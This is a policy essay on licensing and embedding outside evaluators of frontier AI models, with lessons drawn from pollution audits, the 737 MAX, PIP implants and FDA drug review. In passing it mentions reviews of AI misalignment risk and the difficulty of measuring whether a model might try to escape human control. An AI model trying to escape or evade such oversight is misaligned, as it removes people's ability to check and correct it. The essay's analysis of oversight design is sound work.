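If the evaluator decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The evaluator can't block anything itself. For less urgent problems, it can only recommend corrections. The July text doesn't directly require the developer to make them, but the Under Secretary could add that requirement in later rules. Sexton's main complaint is that the bill never requires anyone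 to decide beforehand whether a model should reach the public.

The bill does give evaluators a good reason to report problems. They can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer ignored their advice. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an evaluator only for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone, so an evaluator that was merely careless would risk only its licence. Without some protection from lawsuits, perhaps nobody would take the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt any evaluator.

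### Evaluators inside the company

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. This is close to what Apollo Research has asked for, and it is the only one of the three designs built around watching a company every day.

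On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's earlier terms were much worse. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR had ten business days to test the model's capabilities remotely, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before publishing it (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. The October agreement removed the veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants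 s'installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information.

The first results came on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It is a good sign that METR could publish a disagreement about something so sensitive.

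Readers can't easily judge who was right, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence behind them.

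Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. This precedent is only partly reassuring, even though those supervisors work for a public agency with legal power over the banks. In 2009, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's rules on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

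Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, expects something similar in AI. He told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

### What changed when Gujarat changed who paid

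The best evidence on whether payment matters comes from factory pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The most polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test an alternative, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. They made four changes for the first group:

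1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a friendly one.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that was high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

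The old system missed most violations. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs. The engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Many worked under both systems at the same time, reporting truthfully on plants under the new one while still inventing numbers for plants under the old one. They clearly knew how to measure pollution but had a reason not to under the old system.

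The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, averaged across pollutants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop that size would take a mid-ranked plant to a level that about 58% of the plants used to exceed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the board could order them to close. Better reports would probably have changed much less if nobody could have acted on them.

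The researchers made all the changes at once, at least for the first year, so they couldn't say how much the central fund achieved by itself. It may have needed the repeat measurements to work, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being caught could save money by skipping the visit and making up the readings.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), which reports a companion experiment by the same researchers, suggests that a bigger CAISI might not be enough. The board's own inspectors visited a random group of plants about twice as often, but average pollution hardly fell. The inspectors had already been choosing to visit the plants they suspected most, so many of the extra visits went to plants with less to find. A larger CAISI would need the freedom to spend its time on the most worrying models, not just a quota of routine tests.

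### The 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to act on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, around 1,500 employees did this under a system that began in 2009. Boeing chose and paid them and could end their careers, while an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work.

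The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, to push the nose back down. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A House committee that investigated the crashes found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

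At first the software could move the tail surface by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing let it move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees and operate at low speed. The *Seattle Times* later found that the safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still contained the old figure. Officials deciding what pilots needed to learn about the MAX did not know about the change, and they let Boeing leave the software out of the manual.

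By then, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had handed 79 of the project's 91 certification plans back to Boeing. Some Boeing employees acting for the agency knew about problems and did not report them. In a company survey that year, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people. The second crash was partly the government's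 failure, because by then the FAA had its own estimate of the danger and the power to ground the plane.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf. Managers who interfere with these employees can be fined, and the employees can contact their FAA advisers directly. The agency must review the riskiest new features itself before delegating their certification, and manufacturers must disclose far more about those features.

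But Boeing still employs and pays the people who check its planes. In February 2024, a month after a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight, an expert group created by the Act found that Boeing's reorganised system still left room for retaliation against these employees.

### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a medical device manufacturer hires a private company, called a notified body, instead of applying to a government agency like the FDA. The notified body checks the product or the factory and issues a certificate that allows the device to be sold throughout the European market. Governments approve and supervise the notified bodies, much as the Commerce Department would supervise AI evaluators under the FRONTIER Act.

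Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, which approved the factory's quality system in 1997. Sometime in the next few years, PIP began filling most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that no authority had approved for use in the body.

TÜV's inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2010, and announced every visit in advance. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the evidence before the inspectors came. The inspectors could have cut open an implant and tested the gel, or compared how much approved silicone PIP had bought with how many implants it had sold. They did neither, and European law did not clearly require them to.

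Surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 the French medicines agency sent its own inspectors, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. About 300,000 women in some 65 countries had received PIP implants. Mas went to prison for fraud. TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court ruled that TÜV had been negligent.

A decade earlier, in 2000, government inspectors from the FDA found serious faults in the same factory, which TÜV had approved three years before. They inspected it because PIP wanted to sell saltwater-filled implants in the United States, and the agency sent the company a letter listing at least 11 breaches of US manufacturing rules. The FDA was not looking at the silicone implants and did not uncover the fraud.

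The faults in the three cases differ:

| Case | Payment | Access | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | The main fault: honest auditors lost clients | Good enough; auditors could sample the chimneys | Good enough; the same people measured accurately under the new system |
| 737 MAX | A serious fault: Boeing paid and managed the people who acted for the FAA | The main fault: the FAA did not learn how powerful the software had become | A fault: too few FAA engineers understood the whole system |
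| PIP implants | A possible fault: PIP could have taken its business elsewhere, but nobody has shown that this influenced TÜV | The main fault: announced visits, with no tests of the implants and no check of purchases | Not the problem; a laboratory test could have identified the silicone |

Since the scandal, the EU has required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Manufacturers can still hire their own notified body, so the reform mainly improved inspectors' access to factories and products.

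### Choosing and paying AI evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to place a team of evaluators inside Anthropic. When it announced the arrangement, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR, another evaluator, is funded by donations. It reports that it has never taken funding from an AI company and that it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does use large amounts of free computing credit from AI companies, and its research would presumably be harder without it.

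Having developers pay their evaluators is riskier in AI than in most industries because there are so few clients. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from each of two developers and finds a serious problem at one of them. If it reports the problem, it loses that client and keeps $10 million. If it says nothing, it keeps $20 million, unless the regulator finds out and revokes its licence, leaving it with nothing. On average, it earns more by staying silent if the chance of being caught is below 50%.

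An evaluator with 20 such clients would have far more to lose, so a 5% chance of being caught would be enough to keep it honest. But probably only about five developers are large enough to need a licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act, so the threat of losing a licence will be weaker than it sounds.

Congress could copy most of the Gujarat system without much difficulty. The bill already charges developers a fee to cover registration, and a larger fee could pay for the evaluations. The Under Secretary would then assign the evaluators and move them to a different developer every two or three years. Strictly random assignment might be a bad idea while there are so few evaluators, since a team of biological weapons experts would be wasted on a model whose main danger is hacking. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an evaluator's findings. If these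 assessments were frequent and unpredictable, they would serve the same purpose as Gujarat's engineers. A second team can run the same tests on the same version of a model fairly cheaply.

Personal ties can compromise an evaluator, as can money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and too many personal connections to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

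Others distrust the evaluators' politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Evaluators from this background may be more inclined to find danger than to hide it, so the two complaints imply opposite biases.

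Applying the accountants' standard to AI immediately would probably exclude many of the few people who can do the work. Lawmakers could reasonably start by banning evaluators from owning shares in the developer, requiring them to disclose close relationships, and setting a waiting period before they may take a job there. CAISI would need the same rules, since it recruits from the same small community.

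### What evaluators may see and publish

In September Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The programme OpenAI announced in November gives assessors from four organisations more limited access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors can see some internal models and training processes, but none can read the company's Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

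Apollo Research, one of the four, may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The rule resembles PIP's announced inspections, because the company learns in advance what the outsiders will ask and whom they will ask, although a company does have to protect its secrets and this is only a pilot.

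Publication raises a similar problem because the company alone decides what to redact. Amodei says that Anthropic may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Edwards told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Under the current agreement, METR may at least disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether it mattered to the findings. The FRONTIER Act would go further by giving the government the full report on request and letting officials challenge redactions they consider too broad.

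In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but gives only her own views, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. A financial auditor checks standardised accounts with settled methods, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict is therefore a judgement that other experts might well dispute. Unless those experts can see the evidence behind it, they can't dispute it properly, and the methods won't improve.

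The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a certificate from a licensed evaluator would help a company in a lawsuit even if the test behind it was weak. While the science is this young, a government laboratory or a nonprofit that publishes its doubts may be more useful than a commercial evaluator that has to deliver a verdict.

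### Employees who talk to evaluators

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak described being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

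Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The effect on other staff is the same either way. An OpenAI employee who noticed a problem in November would know that three colleagues had lost their jobs in a dispute that involved an evaluator, and that an Apollo assessor might have to involve the company before hearing the details.

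Existing law offers such an employee only partial protection. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Private evaluators aren't among the listed recipients. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel for reporting incidents to the Commerce Department, but it omits the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft.

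Congress could fill the gap by treating an employee's conversation with a licensed evaluator like a report to the regulator and making it an offence to punish the employee for it, much as the 2020 aviation law did for Boeing's staff. Evaluators would have to accept the same duty of secrecy as government inspectors. A developer could still dismiss someone who sent its model weights to a competitor, but it would have to show that this was the reason, not the conversation with the evaluator.

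## How well has mandatory testing worked for drugs?

Independent funding and good access help an evaluator produce an honest result, but someone still has to act on it. Since 1962, the FDA has been able to refuse drugs that are unsafe or don't work, so its record shows how much harm testing can prevent when a regulator can block a product.

### What the large trials catch

Many drugs that look promising in small trials fail in large ones. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2016) covers 640 new drugs that entered their final trials between 1998 and 2008. By 2015, 344 had failed, the FDA had approved 230, and other countries had approved the remaining 66. Some companies gave up for commercial reasons, but 195 drugs failed because they did not work well enough and 59 because of safety concerns. Those two groups make up 40% of the 640 drugs.

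Torcetrapib, a heart drug from Pfizer, is one of the clearest examples. It raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in Phase 2, and Pfizer reportedly spent more than $800 million on it. Pfizer then gave over 15,000 patients a standard cholesterol drug plus either torcetrapib or a placebo. The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) reports that torcetrapib improved cholesterol again, but patients who took it were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die. Pfizer stopped the trial three years early. By then, 93 patients had died in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the placebo group. At that rate, a million similar patients taking the drug for as long would have suffered about 4,500 extra deaths.

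Eli Lilly's semagacestat failed in a similar way. It reduced blood levels of amyloid-beta, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In a Phase 3 trial of more than 1,500 patients, it reduced the protein again, but the thinking and daily functioning of patients who took it declined faster than those of patients on a placebo, and their risk of skin cancer was at least twice as high.

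Cholesterol and amyloid are only surrogates for patients' health, but early trials can mislead even when they measure health directly. In a blinded trial of 399 stroke patients, a clotting drug called NovoSeven reduced deaths and disability. In a second trial, with nearly 850 patients, it reduced neither and increased the number of dangerous blood clots.

The FDA chose its 22 cases to show the value of Phase 3 at a time when people were proposing alternatives to it, so the cases don't show how often such reversals happen. The 640 drugs are better evidence of their frequency.

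In most of these cases the FDA never had to refuse approval. Companies abandon most failing drugs before they apply, partly because they know the agency would reject them. The number of refusals a regulator issues is therefore a poor measure of how much its veto achieves.

### What the trials miss

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017) reports that 32% of the drugs later had a safety problem that led to an FDA safety communication, a boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or withdrawal from the market. The first problem typically emerged about four years after approval.

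Only three of the 123 safety events were withdrawals, affecting 1.4% of the drugs. For the rest, the FDA decided that doctors needed to know more about the risks, and the drug stayed on sale. So drugs that passed the trials rarely turned out to be too dangerous to sell, but the trials often missed some of their risks.

Some kinds of approval did much worse than others:

| Kind of drug or approval | Rate of later safety events, compared with other drugs |
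|---|---|
| Psychiatric drugs | 3.8 times |
| Accelerated approval, based on early evidence | 2.2 times |
| Biologics, such as antibodies and vaccines | 1.9 times |
| Approval shortly before a review deadline | 1.9 times |
| Review completed in under 200 days | 0.5 times |

The last row suggests that speed alone doesn't cause the problems. Reviewers can probably finish quickly when the evidence for a drug is clear, and such a drug is less likely to turn out differently than they expected.

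Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck, was one of the most harmful drugs to pass mandatory testing. The FDA approved it in 1999 after trials with about 5,000 people, most of whom took it for less than a year. In 2000, a larger trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. That was possible, and the trial had no placebo group to settle the question. The FDA did not add the heart findings to the label until 2002.

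In 2004, a Merck trial found that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The trial had enrolled about 2,600 people to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. For every 100 patients treated for a year, there were 1.5 heart attacks, strokes and similar events on Vioxx and 0.78 on a placebo. The gap appeared only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug that September, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

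A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra heart attack or stroke every three years, among people who were often old enough to be at risk anyway. Thalidomide's injuries were so unusual that two doctors could trace them to the drug, but Vioxx's looked like ordinary heart disease. An AI model that made online fraud slightly more common would be just as hard to identify from incident reports. To detect the effect, someone would have to compare people who had access to the model with similar people who did not, which is difficult once everybody has it.

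### Deadlines and the fees behind them

By the early 1990s, companies and patient groups were complaining that the FDA took too long to review drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA promised to decide on most applications within 12 months, or within six for a "priority" drug that offered a significant improvement. The 12-month deadline was cut to ten months in 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

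If the FDA misses a review deadline, the company still can't sell the drug, so the pressure on the agency to meet its deadlines comes through its budget. By 2008, fees from drug companies paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, and Congress has to renew those fees every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA writes a "commitment letter" listing what it will do in exchange for the money, as *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* explains. An agency that kept missing its targets would have a weak case for another five years of funding.

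In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether this pressure led to worse decisions. They found that 14% of the drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline later received a severe warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the drugs it had approved at other times.

The FDA said it could not reproduce Carpenter's numbers. Its deputy director for drugs also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many more. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, the corrected figures showed serious problems in 15% of the 88 drugs approved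 near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 drugs would have had serious problems, rather than about 13.

A longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), showed that the deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a peak that did not exist before 1992. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had about three times the odds of a later boxed warning and seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers suspect that reviewers short of time skimp on the final stage, when they decide what the label should say and how to manage the risks.

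Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and allowing for other differences between the drugs, they found no statistically significant link between time pressure and later safety problems. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also challenged the 2008 study.

In the 2008 study, drugs that missed the deadline did better than those approved just before it. This counts against the explanation that difficult drugs take longer to review and so are more likely to still be waiting when the deadline comes, because drugs that missed the deadline should then have done at least as badly. Downing's group also found a deadline effect, using a different set of drugs and another definition of a safety problem. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern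 with unwritten deadlines. Regulators approve more drugs just before major national holidays, for instance, and those drugs have more serious adverse effects, including deaths.

So the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain, and it should worry anyone drafting an AI law that gives examiners 21 or 30 days. Barring release until the review is finished protects the public when examiners miss a deadline, but it does not stop them from rushing an approval to meet one. The FDA responded sensibly in 2008 by telling managers that they could miss a deadline if they had to.

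### Sold first, confirmed later

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to give a drug for a serious disease "accelerated approval" based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can start selling the drug but has to run another trial to confirm that it works. The FDA created this route during the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying while they waited for trials to finish. Cancer drugs now account for more than 80% of these approvals.

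The early trials are often small. Among the 32 approvals examined in *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*, the median number of patients was 164 in the trials before approval and 520 in the trials meant to confirm the benefit. Even if all 164 took the drug, there was only about a 15% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed the 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, 33 had earned ordinary approval for their original use and 11 had lost approval for that use. The other eight still had only accelerated approval, at least four years after they went on sale. The FDA had taken safety action on 36 of the 52, mostly by adding warnings. The study had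 no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so it can't show how many of these actions were due to the faster route.

They also found that the FDA took safety action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose follow-up trials had to examine safety, but only 24 of the other 39. Those 13 may have been riskier to begin with, but companies that have to look for side effects will also find more of them. A clean record after release can therefore mean that nobody looked hard for problems.

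Many companies finish confirmatory trials late. In September 2022 the health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 of which had at least one trial past its original completion date. A company waiting for approval loses sales while a trial is delayed, but once the drug is on sale, the company earns money during the delay, and a bad result could end those sales.

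The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 after a trial with 463 women, on condition that the company ran a larger one. American doctors were soon prescribing Makena, and few women would risk getting a placebo when they could have the drug, so the company recruited about three-quarters of the 1,700 participants abroad. The results came out in 2019, eight years after approval. About 11% of the women gave birth before 35 weeks whether they took Makena or a placebo.

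In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later, and argued that the women in the second trial had been at lower risk than typical American patients. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023. Makena had been on sale for 12 years, including four after it failed the trial that was supposed to justify its approval.

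In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, because it removed amyloid from the brain, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed a benefit to patients. Patients on an earlier drug, semagacestat, had declined faster even though it lowered amyloid-beta in their blood. The two drugs work differently, so semagacestat's failure did not prove that Aduhelm would fail, but it was a good reason to find out quickly whether Aduhelm helped patients. The FDA gave Biogen about nine years to finish a confirmatory trial, and Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 before the trial was complete.

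Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it must set a target date for finishing the trial. Companies must report progress every six months. The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug and made it an offence not to carry out the trial with due diligence.

The FDA will still have to use these powers. It could already fine companies for neglecting some kinds of follow-up study, but it would first let them correct the problem voluntarily. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that a search of the FDA's warning letters since 2012 found only one about a late study of this kind.

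The European Union has a simpler safeguard. Its equivalent of accelerated approval lasts one year, so the company has to apply for renewal every year, whereas the FDA had to build a case for withdrawing Makena's approval. European regulators usually grant the renewal.

### What patients lose by waiting

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 rules. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and only about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict that the higher rate would have continued without the law. He then used sales to estimate the value patients lost by having fewer new drugs, and subtracted what they saved by not buying useless ones. By his estimate, the law harmed patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on all their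 prescriptions.

Critics objected that sales reflect what doctors and patients believe about a drug, which may be wrong. Congress had passed the law because companies were selling drugs on weak evidence. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products from before 1962, it found about 1,050 of them ineffective. If many of the "missing" drugs would also have been ineffective, patients lost much less than Peltzman thought.

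The number of new drugs was also falling for other reasons. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The remaining difference, roughly twofold, could be due to American regulation. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced innovation, but he blamed it for too much of the decline.

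Delays in approving drugs led to deaths. European doctors were using beta blockers for heart disease years before the FDA approved the first one for heart attack survivors in 1981, a use expected to save thousands of American lives a year. But earlier access also harmed patients in Britain, where practolol, a beta blocker that went on sale in 1970, damaged some people's eyes so badly that its maker withdrew it from general use within about five years.

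The United States has since become one of the fastest countries at reviewing new drugs. In a 2012 comparison of drug reviews from 2001 to 2010, Downing and colleagues found that the FDA took a median of 303 days to complete its first review, while Canada's regulator took 352 and Europe's 366. Of the drugs that both the FDA and the European agency approved, about 64% reached the United States first. The FDA had kept its veto and its requirement for proof that a drug works, so much of the old delay must have come from a shortage of reviewers and a lack of urgency, which money and deadlines could fix.

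Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the 1992 law saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn at no more than 56,000 years, even if the law caused all of it. They did not count harm from drugs that stayed on the market, so the true balance is less favourable. But deadlines can be worth having even if they cause some bad approvals.

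*Special FDA designations for drug development* reports that drugs with priority review gave the typical patient the equivalent of 64 extra days of healthy life, while drugs with standard review gave less than three. Priority drugs were also twice as likely to need label changes later. Faster review makes much more sense when a drug may bring a large health benefit.

### The FDA since 2025

The FDA has lost many of the people who made those faster reviews possible. In April 2025 the government cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, more than one in six. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, an article on drugs that damage the heart, reports that the division answering safety questions from doctors and the public lost at least 75% of its staff, and predicts slower reviews and later detection of side effects. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency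 still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026.

In June 2025 the agency also announced vouchers that promise a decision in one to two months, instead of ten to twelve, for companies whose drugs serve national priorities. These priorities include making medicines in the United States and, under later criteria, selling them more cheaply. A lower price does not make a drug's safety data quicker to check. If the deadline studies are right, these very short reviews carry the most risk.

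An opinion article, Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), goes further and accuses the Trump administration of tying certain approvals to political considerations. The FDA has become more open in one respect. In July 2025 it began publishing its rejection letters, so outsiders can now check some of its reasons for turning drugs down, although the letters can't show whether it approved other drugs too easily.

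The FDA's leadership has changed repeatedly. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that his temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, resigned effective December 4. The White House had just withdrawn its nominee for the permanent job. Gardner (2026) describes the new acting head, Sara Brenner, as a White House policy aide in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. Some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent chief for the rest of Trump's term. Drug companies still need the FDA's approval, but the official in charge came straight from the White House and did not need Senate confirmation.

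## Would mandatory testing be too slow, too costly or open to abuse?

American drug regulation keeps harmful medicines off the market, but it has also made patients wait for good ones. Critics of an "FDA for AI" expect delays to do even more harm with AI, and they expect big companies and politicians to use the regulator for their own purposes.

### What a delay would cost

After Kevin Hassett compared AI models to drugs in May, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argued that delaying a model does wider harm than delaying a drug. A late drug hurts people with one disease, but a frontier model can help doctors read scans, banks detect fraud and engineers find security flaws, and a delay holds back all of them. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. The public blames the FDA for approving a harmful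 drug but rarely notices the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for a good one, so the agency has a reason to be too cautious, and an AI regulator would have the same one.

The point about incentives is a good one, but comparing years with months exaggerates the problem. Research and human trials take up most of a drug's 10 to 15 years. The FDA's first review took a median of 303 days in the 2000s, and the waits in current AI proposals are much shorter. Senator Warner's bills would give the government 21 or 45 days with a model, and Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days between models. Examiners can also test thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas nobody could have shortened the 18 months Vioxx took to show its effect on the heart.

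Still, 90 days is a long time in this industry. Anthropic alone announced major models in April, June and September 2026, about 75 days apart on average. If a regulator took 90 days over each model but could examine several at once, every release would be 90 days late, which is inconvenient, but the delay wouldn't grow. If it could examine only one at a time, then at that pace each model would wait 15 days longer than the last before its review began. The fifth would wait 60 days before its 90-day review.

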